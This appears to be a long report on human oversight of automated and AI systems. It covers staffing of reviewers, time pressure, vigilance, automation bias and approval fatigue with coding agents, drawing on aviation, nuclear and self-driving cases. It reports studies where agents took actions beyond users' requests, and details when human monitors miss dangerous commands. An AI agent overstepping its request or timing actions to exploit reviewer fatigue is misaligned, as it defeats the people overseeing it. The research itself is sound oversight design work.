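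The NRC presents this factor of two as an illustration and does not require it. Six people set it by judgement because the NRC had searched for data and found none it could use. The guide also warns that operators can be too optimistic about how long their actions take, which is a reason to time people instead of asking them.

The closest existing source was ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American Nuclear Society standard on operator response times dating from 1984. The NRC agreed with its principle of leaving a safety margin but judged the times in the 1994 edition too broad, and probably too cautious, for most actions during a fire. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for such actions.

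### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX shows the danger of assuming how people will respond without testing it under realistic conditions. The aircraft had a software function called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically, based on a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On two flights this sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

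*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined Boeing's analysis. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS moved, and counteract it immediately. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which included switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed these assumptions.

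Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, not the sensor fault that triggered it. On the real flights, the sensor fault also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots therefore had to diagnose the problem amid several alarms that the test had left out.

The flight recorder data suggest that the pilots found it harder to diagnose the problem than to notice it. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and about three seconds later the captain began to counter it. By design, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after a pilot's correction. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew kept correcting the movement without switching off the stabiliser motor.

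On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They switched off the motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again, then adjusted the stabiliser by hand until they landed. In the NRC's terms, recovery was feasible, since this crew managed it, but the two crashes showed that it wasn't reliable. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the motor too, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and the recorder data suggest that they later switched the motor back on.

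Boeing had evidence of slower reactions years earlier. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS failure, and described it as "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee (2020). The response time assumed in federal guidelines was four seconds. In a November 2012 email reported by Fortune (2020), a Boeing employee noted the long reaction time and asked whether the company should raise the system's risk rating. Boeing still concluded that crews would typically react within four seconds. It has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, CBS News reported.

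The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. Organisations that test overseers of AI can make Boeing's mistake by planting one error in an otherwise tidy file when the overseer has little else to do. The test should include whatever else would compete for the overseer's attention when the system fails.

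### Applying the method to a queue

In the benefits office, staffing, rather than an alarm, determines the time available. The staff have 3,600 minutes a day in total, or three minutes per file.

To find the time required, the office should time a proper check. Suppose it takes eight minutes:

| Part of the check | What the reviewer does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Opens the file and finds both original records | 4 |
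| Diagnosing | Compares names, dates of birth and addresses | 2 |
| Deciding | Approves, rejects or refers the case | 1 |
| Acting | Records the reason and sends the decision | 1 |

With three minutes per file, the reviewer has to move on before both records are open.

At eight minutes each, 1,200 files need 9,600 minutes, or 160 hours, of checking a day. If reviewers spent all six hours checking, the office would need 27 of them. That leaves no room for a difficult file, a question from a colleague or a computer that won't start. A safer plan might assume 80% utilisation, meaning that each reviewer spends 4.8 of the six hours checking. The office would then need 34 reviewers.

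On the same assumption, the ten existing reviewers can properly check 360 files a day. If the other 840 wait, the backlog reaches 16,800 after 20 working days. If reviewers approve them unread, about 42 people a day wrongly lose their payments, and a proper check could have exposed roughly 30 of those mistakes.

The office could also reduce the time each check takes. If the software opened both original records automatically and cut the first step from four minutes to one, a check would take five minutes and the office would need 21 reviewers instead of 34.

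The eight-minute estimate should come from a trial like the NRC's, with randomly chosen reviewers and ordinary files. The office has no reason to borrow the factor of two, which the specialists chose for fires, but it should still consider what its trial left out. If one file in ten needed 20 minutes, the average would rise to 9.2 minutes and the number of reviewers to 39.

Outdated income records need a separate calculation because reviewers can catch these errors only by phone. Suppose 400 files a day rely on an income record, and each call takes 15 minutes, including failed attempts. The calls would take 100 hours a day and require another 21 reviewers. They would find at most 15 errors a day, so each error found would take at least six hours and 40 minutes of work. Prompting claimants to confirm their income first would probably be cheaper.

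### Why a busy reviewer becomes a slow one

Even when staff have enough hours in total, a case may wait too long for its turn. Suppose the office gives one reviewer the urgent cases, which arrive throughout the day and take eight minutes each on average. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average time between a case's arrival and its completion:

mean time in system = service time / (1 − utilisation)

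At 80% utilisation, the average time from arrival to completion is 8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes. On average, there are four cases ahead of a new one, counting the one on the reviewer's screen. Those take 32 minutes, and the new case takes another eight. At 95% there are 19 cases ahead on average, and the total is 160 minutes.

The average can hide missed deadlines. If each urgent case needs a decision within an hour, the same model gives the share that would be late:

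| Utilisation | Cases ahead on arrival, on average | Mean time in system | Share taking over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 minutes | 2% |
| 80% | 4 | 40 minutes | 22% |
| 90% | 9 | 80 minutes | 47% |
| 95% | 19 | 160 minutes | 69% |

More than a fifth of the urgent desk's cases would miss its one-hour limit, but a manager who saw only the 40-minute average might think the desk was meeting it.

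The formula assumes that one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival and that no case leaves the queue. Cases must arrive at random, at a steady average rate, for long enough that the queue settles down. Checking times must follow an exponential distribution, in which many checks are short and a few are very long. If every check took exactly eight minutes, the average at 80% utilisation would be 24 minutes instead of 40. Sharing a queue helps even more. With ten reviewers taking cases from one line, and the other assumptions unchanged, the average would be about 10 minutes at 80% and 21 at 95%. Sudden surges would lengthen the delays.

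None of these averages applies to the office's main queue, which requires 9,600 minutes of work a day when only 3,600 are available. Keeping up would take more than 100% utilisation, so the backlog keeps growing.

The formula also assumes that reviewers keep spending eight minutes on a check however long the queue gets. They may speed up, especially if they have a daily quota. If the office receives 1,200 files a day, employs ten reviewers and has no backlog, the reviewers must be skipping part of the check, so the manager shouldn't be reassured.

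### What people do with AI advice when they hurry

Experiments consistently show that people work faster, and often less accurately, when they have less time. Results conflict on whether people under time pressure also become more likely to follow bad advice from AI.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with advice from a real AI model. They had a 10-second countdown for half the images in each round.

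The researchers counted harmful switches, in which an expert was right alone but wrong after seeing wrong advice. An answer was right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used for a type of genetic test. Harmful switches made up 19 of 280 judgements (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown.

The mistakes were larger under pressure, however. Among the harmful switches, estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Each group had only 19 cases, the errors varied widely, and the researchers did not report a statistical test, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that the experts relied more on the AI overall when under pressure. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, their average rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a statistically significant increase.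 The advice still reduced the average error both with and without the countdown.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave online participants logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. The researchers measured overreliance as how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its answer wasn't the best one.

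In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw the AI's answer at the start, overreliance was 56% with timers and 51% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who had worked under a timer kept working quickly once it was gone, which made the two conditions more alike.

The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of its 316 participants only one condition, for 20 minutes:

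| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer shown first: overreliance | 41% | 59% |
| AI answer shown first: time per puzzle | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| AI answer shown first: accuracy score | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Decide-first review: overreliance | 36% | 44% |
| Decide-first review: time per puzzle | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Decide-first review: accuracy score | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| No AI: accuracy score | 0.66 | 0.51 |

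In decide-first review, participants recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's. When timed, participants who saw the AI's answer first overrelied on it more than those who decided first, but they were faster and about as accurate. As in the benefits office, similar overall accuracy can hide missed errors. Participants without AI also did much worse under pressure, so removing the advice would not have solved the problem.

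In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* (Shajari, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 30 computing students helped an AI agent play the video game Pac-Man. The agent occasionally asked which way to move. In one round the students could take as long as they liked to answer, and in another the agent ignored advice that took more than five seconds. According to questionnaires, the time limit didn't change their trust in the AI, but it appeared to reduce their confidence in themselves. An overseer who doubts their own judgement might be slower to overrule a machine, though the experiment didn't test that.

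### Where the findings conflict

The results differ most clearly on overreliance. Under time pressure, it rose sharply in the second puzzle experiment, but harmful switches among the pathology experts became no more frequent. This may partly be because the studies measured different things. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which the expert had previously been right alone, whereas Swaroop and colleagues counted every match with an inferior or wrong answer, including any that participants would have reached without help. People make more mistakes of their own when they hurry, so the AI may not have caused some of those matches. The pathology study may also have been too small to detect a change in frequency.

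In a 2023 study by Cao and others, however, which Swaroop and colleagues describe, people decided first and then saw the AI's answer. Giving them less time to revise their decision usually made them rely on the AI less. One explanation for the conflicting findings might be that people under pressure do whatever takes least effort, so they accept the AI's answer if they see it first but keep their own if they have already decided. No experiment described here tests this directly. If so, making overseers decide before they see the AI's answer could lead them to ignore good advice as well as bad when time pressure is severe.

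Earlier studies of automated decision aids agree more closely on accuracy. Shajari and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey, who found that time pressure tended to make decisions less accurate and that people using an aid did worse than the aid alone. They also cite Tatasciore and Loft, who found that a more transparent aid improved accuracy but didn't remove the harm from time pressure.

These experiments differ from work in a benefits office. Participants had everything they needed for the puzzles on the screen, whereas a reviewer may have to look for a missing record. The AI's answer was wrong or inferior in 40% of the puzzles, which often reminded participants to be careful, while only 5% of the office's recommendations are wrong. The pathology experts were closer to real overseers, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel time pressure from their workload, not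 from a countdown on each image. People can concentrate harder for ten seconds, or for a 20-minute session, than they can for six hours.

These experiments therefore support a cautious assumption that hurried reviewers will rely more on the system, particularly if they see its recommendation first. The experiments don't show what share of errors reviewers would catch at three minutes per file. To find that out, the office would have to have its reviewers work on the same kinds of files for a full working day, at three minutes per file and at eight, and compare the share of errors they catch at each pace.

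## Planning for lapses of attention

An overseer who has enough time for every check may still stop paying close attention partway through a shift. Psychologists began to study this in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force asked for help with radar operators who seemed to miss more the longer they watched their screens.

Norman Mackworth tested military personnel with a dial like a clock face. Its pointer moved in single steps, and they had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of a two-hour session. According to Noyes, they also took longer to respond. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Noyes adds that Mackworth got better results with shorter work periods, breaks, feedback and, temporarily, amphetamines.

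Mackworth's clock test most resembles the job of a human on the loop, who may watch for hours without having to do anything. A human in the loop is busier. Unlike Mackworth's subjects, people in both roles usually watch a system that is right most of the time, and they often have other work to do.

### Reliable machines get less attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to notice any malfunction the routine missed.

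For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Participants with the alternating routine caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with a constant routine caught 33%. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes of automation.

The researchers also tested people who had no steering or fuel to manage. These participants caught the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So the failures were easy enough to see, and the other participants missed them because they were attending to steering and fuel.

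When reliability was constant, attention lapsed with the poor routine as well as the good one, so an organisation can't assume that a mediocre system will keep its overseers alert. It might do better to consider what other tasks they have. An engineer who supervises a software agent while answering email is much like the participants who had to steer while monitoring. The experiment doesn't show how quickly that engineer's attention would drift, because malfunctions in the simulation came far more often than they would in a real cockpit, and most software agents don't fail at regular intervals.

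### Pilots who trusted the warning

Psychologists divide automation bias into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem the automation did not report, and commission errors, in which the person follows a wrong instruction from it.

Professional pilots make both kinds of error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose computer screens replace most of the traditional dials, to fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. One failure was a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, but virtually all the pilots still shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000).

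When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An overseer who is asked by an investigator what they checked before approving something may therefore sincerely give a wrong answer. A log of which records the overseer opened would be better evidence.

The researchers tried to make some pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

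In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared 80 students doing a simpler flight task with and without an automated aid to test whether having the aid left them worse off. The task included 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and the aid failed to announce six of them.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 89 | 84 |
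| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |

The aid improved the students' performance overall but made them much worse at noticing the events it missed.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.9 of them on average. They knew the gauges were always right and the aid wasn't. They even underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling overseers a system's true error rate may therefore not be enough to stop them from relying on it too much. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds.

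Skitka then tested possible remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction or telling students that they must verify instructions. Explaining omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.8 out of six with the usual training to 2.6, but had no effect on omission errors.

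That gives some support to the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. A person who knows about the bias can decide to double-check an instruction when it arrives. Knowing about the bias does less to prevent omission errors, because nothing arrives to prompt a check. The result for pairs is less relevant to the Act's rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match, because Skitka's pairs shared one screen and the second student also had multiplication problems to solve.

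### Is it complacency or a sensible use of time?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed these experiments and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. People become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and they attend to the work that seems to need it. As long as nothing goes wrong, they have no reason to change the habit. They may also look straight at a gauge that contradicts the automation without taking in the reading.

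Their review found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and automation bias affected teams as well as individuals. They write that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's finding if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the students who learned about the errors still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six. An organisation that appoints senior staff as overseers may gain a lot from their knowledge of the work, but it shouldn't expect them to be immune to complacency or automation bias.

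Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the concept of complacency in 2000, arguing that calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming the operator for failing to detect signals (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). Someone with several jobs can't watch all of them all the time, and it makes sense to look least often at the one that rarely fails, so even an ideal monitor would miss some failures. To show that a person was complacent, an investigator has to work out how often they should have checked and show that they checked less often.

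A simple model illustrates the point. Suppose an overseer checks a system every *T* minutes, and each check costs *c*, measured in minutes of other work. Failures occur at a rate of *f* per minute, and each does harm worth *h* for every minute it continues. A failure lasts *T*/2 minutes on average before the next check, so the total cost per minute is:

cost = *c*/*T* + *fhT*/2

The cost is lowest when:

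*T* = √(2*c*/*fh*)

If a check takes one minute, a failure occurs every 1,000 minutes on average, and each minute of failure is as bad as losing five minutes of work, the overseer should check every 20 minutes. If the system becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval rises to 200 minutes. An overseer who gradually moves from the first schedule to the second as the system improves is acting correctly.

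Suppose a failure will cause serious harm unless someone stops it within two minutes. An overseer who looks every 20 minutes will catch only one failure in ten in time. To catch them all, they would have to watch almost continuously, and Mackworth's results suggest they could not keep that up. The fault would lie with whoever designed the job, and reprimanding the overseer for complacency would leave the next one just as likely to fail.

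Researchers have tried to set such a standard for flight-simulation experiments like Parasuraman's. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how participants should have divided their attention, given the losses from neglecting each task. In that model, unlike in the formula above, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constantly reliable automation monitored in a way that led to greater losses. So some of what psychologists call complacency seems to be a mistake, at least by that model's standard. Both models depend on the losses their designers assume, and an organisation that sets a checking schedule should write down its own assumptions.

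### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in a short task with nothing else to do. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, because people who seldom find anything learn to stop searching sooner.

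An improvement to an AI system can therefore make its overseers worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose an upgrade cut the benefits office's wrong recommendations from 60 a day to six, and the reviewers' catch rate then fell from 75% to 50%. Three people a day would wrongly lose their payments, compared with 15 before. The upgrade would still be well worthwhile, but a manager who assumed the old catch rate would expect only one or two people a day to be affected.

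The rare-target effect also limits what we can learn about real oversight from experiments on AI advice. Someone who did well on the logic puzzles described earlier, where the AI was often wrong, might do much worse with a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

### Approval fatigue

AI agents are particularly difficult for people to oversee. An agent that writes software may ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, and nearly all the requests are harmless. The user then scrutinizes the requests less, which is called approval fatigue.

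Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, measured how well people handle such requests in an experiment it published in August 2026. As Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it, a catch rate of 13.6%. (Approving it did no damage, because the command never ran.)

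Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is at most part of the problem. Even if breaks restored everyone to their early performance, testers would still approve roughly five out of six dangerous commands.

These figures have several limitations. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells an automated alternative to manual approval and published the study to explain why it was making that alternative the default. It doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the dangerous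 command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as working faster.

Anthropic also reported that its customers reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people think harder about a plan than about one command. It isn't proof, because a plan gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just be a convenient way to ask for changes. Approving 97% of requests also isn't a fault in itself if nearly all of them are safe.

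Other studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to one company's testers. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had told the agent to go ahead without asking, rather than answer hundreds of prompts per session.

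What happens over months is less clear. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
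| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Those who became more approving also tended to comment less. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. The agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. The reviewers' growing backlogs might also have contributed: the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

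### The Uber crash in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when an organisation relies on one person's attention and does little to maintain it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

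According to the NTSB's investigation, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second after it detected a danger, to avoid stopping for false alarms. They had also disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking while their own system was driving, and were relying on the operator to intervene when the car did not brake.

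The operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had the evidence, the authority and probably the time that the competence condition requires, but not the attention.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little to prevent complacency. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, which the NTSB said made the poor supervision worse.

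That criticism need not conflict with Skitka's finding that a second person made no difference, because her students were trying to do the task and overlooked some events, whereas Uber's operator had largely stopped watching. A colleague in the next seat may not notice every hazard, but would probably object to an operator looking at a phone while the car drove itself through a city at night.

### Fewer and weightier requests

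The most obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often, and about things that deserve thought. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting all the changes together, so the reviewer can judge related actions as a whole. The difference between rejection rates for plans and single requests is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people catch more dangerous actions this way.

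*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. In its experiment, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of those seven. Another group first set rules for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule always allowed the action, never allowed it or required the agent to ask.

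The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but 148 of the overreaching actions (60%) went ahead. Users had personally approved 133 of these, because they had mostly chosen "ask" when they set their rules. The experiment shows that people may not use the time they save to check the remaining prompts more carefully. It doesn't show that fewer prompts made people careless, because the groups also differed in other ways.

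Broader approvals also leave more of an agent's actions unchecked. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some products replace step-by-step approval with a single approval for a plan or a whole session. If the agent departs from the plan, or something unexpected happens during the session, nobody has approved what it does next.

The benefits office would face the same trade-off. Suppose its software compared the identity records and sent reviewers only the 150 files a day in which the details differed, and these contained 40 of the 45 identity errors. More than a quarter of those files would be wrong, instead of one in 20, so errors would no longer be rare. Checking them at eight minutes each would take 20 hours. At 80% utilisation, the ten existing reviewers have 48 hours a day for checking, so they could also check 210 files chosen at random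 from the rest.

But 840 suspensions a day would take effect with no human review. Data protection law would probably treat these as solely automated decisions and restrict them accordingly. Still, this would be more honest than having reviewers approve the same 840 files unread.

The number of requests matters, and so does the design of the screen, including how each request is worded and laid out and whether the reviewer sees the evidence or the system's answer first.

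### Shorter watches

The evidence for shorter watches is older and firmer. Mackworth found that breaks and shorter work periods improved detection, and in Parasuraman's simulation the harm from constant reliability appeared within about 20 minutes. Neither result establishes how long a watch over an AI system should be. An organisation could start with half an hour of continuous monitoring, then compare the catch rate at the beginning and end of each watch and adjust the length.

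For people who approve requests, attention may depend more on the number of decisions than on the time spent. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 requests, which a busy user of a coding agent might reach in a morning. A reviewer in the benefits office who spends eight minutes on each file makes about 36 decisions a day, while one who spends three minutes makes 120. Proper checks might therefore reduce fatigue as well as give reviewers time to find the errors. However, reviewing benefits files is so different from approving a coding agent's requests that the figure of 50 may not apply.

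Breaks cost money, so the staffing calculation needs to include them. The plan for 34 reviewers gave each one 72 minutes a day away from checking. A ten-minute break every hour would use 60 of those minutes and leave only 12 for difficult files, questions and computer trouble. If managers add breaks without adding staff, reviewers will probably hurry to make up the time.

Someone also has to cover the breaks of a human on the loop, unless the system pauses while they rest.

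### Rotation

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one reviews too large a share of an agent's code, and having a second person check the work of anyone who has given many approvals in a row. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it, and splitting long or high-stakes monitoring shifts among several people.

These are sensible proposals, but neither paper tested them. Yu and colleagues' evidence supports rotation only if approvals rose because of habituation. If the agents had improved instead, rotation would replace reviewers who knew the agents well with others who didn't. Experience is valuable in this work. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could resist faulty risk scores partly because they knew what a worrying call sounded like.

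Rotation also requires a handover. An incoming overseer who doesn't know that an agent has already failed twice that morning may approve a third attempt. For a system that acts within seconds, the two overseers should overlap for a few minutes so that one can watch while the other explains. A simpler form of rotation would keep reviewers on the same system but vary their work, such as by alternating an hour of checking recommendations with an hour of answering claimants' appeals. Answering appeals would also remind reviewers how a wrongful suspension affects someone.

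### Returning the task to the person

The last option is to have the overseer do the automated task by hand from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using a similar flight simulation. Participants detected few of the automation's failures in their first 40 minutes with it. Some then did the engine-monitoring task by hand for ten minutes before it was automated again. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than participants whose task had stayed automated.

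Performance improved both when everyone took the task back at a fixed time and when only those who had been monitoring poorly did so. A fixed schedule is easier to run because the organisation doesn't need to measure each person's performance first. But the experiment lasted only three half-hour sessions, so it can't show how long the benefit would last in a job that people do for years.

For the benefits office, returning the task would mean giving reviewers some files without the system's recommendation and asking them to decide from the original records. If each reviewer did two of these files a day, at 30 minutes each, the office would lose ten hours of reviewers' time a day, enough for 75 ordinary checks. Its staff would gain practice, which also helps prevent the loss of skill that comes with long use of automation.

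This option suits work that a person can still do at a tolerable speed. A driver can take the wheel for ten minutes, and a caseworker can decide a claim by hand. An engineer can't match the pace of an agent that edits hundreds of files a minute, but could do one of its smaller tasks from start to finish, including running the commands they would otherwise have approved.

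## Designing the screen, the alarms and the approval request

A rested overseer with enough time can still fail if the screen doesn't show a problem or shows it incorrectly. Engineers in nuclear and chemical plants learned this from accidents. The rules they wrote afterwards also apply to much of what an AI system sends its overseer, including alerts and requests for approval.

### Three Mile Island

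Early on 28 March 1979, water pumps failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened to release the pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed. According to the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the indicator light in the control room showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close.

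Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system, worried that the whole system was filling up, and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This uncovered much of the reactor core and severely damaged it. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

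The operators had plenty of information, but much of it was useless. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Operator Craig Faust told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point. The panel displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but the commission noted that it did not directly show that this combination meant the water was turning to steam.

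The control room had problems on ordinary days too. A shift supervisor testified to the commission that it never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, and operators said a maintenance tag had covered the light for one of the emergency water valves. After an incident in 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, and the company did nothing.

The commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to pass on warnings from an earlier incident. A better control room alone might therefore not have prevented the accident, but the commission's members agreed that a few fairly cheap improvements to the room could have made it much easier to manage.

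### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the previous five hours. HSE's accident summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The displays gave no overview of the process, and the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. As at Three Mile Island, the screens were only part of the problem. HSE also lists inadequate maintenance and a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed.

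In both accidents the control room displayed the wrong position for a valve. The light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve as if it were the valve's actual position, and a software agent's status messages can easily mislead in the same way. "Email sent" may mean only that the agent called the email program. An overseer's screen should take its status from the mail server, folder or bank account that the action was supposed to change.

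### What counts as an alarm, and how many are too many

The main industrial guide to alarms is EEMUA 191, first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported the release of a fourth edition in December 2024. HSE contributed to the guide, and EEMUA says the international standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 align with it.

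In these documents, an alarm signals a problem that the operator has to act on. HSE adds that every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out before the situation gets worse. A message that requires no action may belong in a log, but it shouldn't flash or make a noise.

The documents also set numerical targets. The targets below come from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2.

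| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for about a day or longer | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | |

An alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. An average of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess the situation, correct it and see the readings recover before the next alarm. If far more than 5% of alarms have the highest priority, either the plant is grossly unsafe or someone has set the priorities wrongly.

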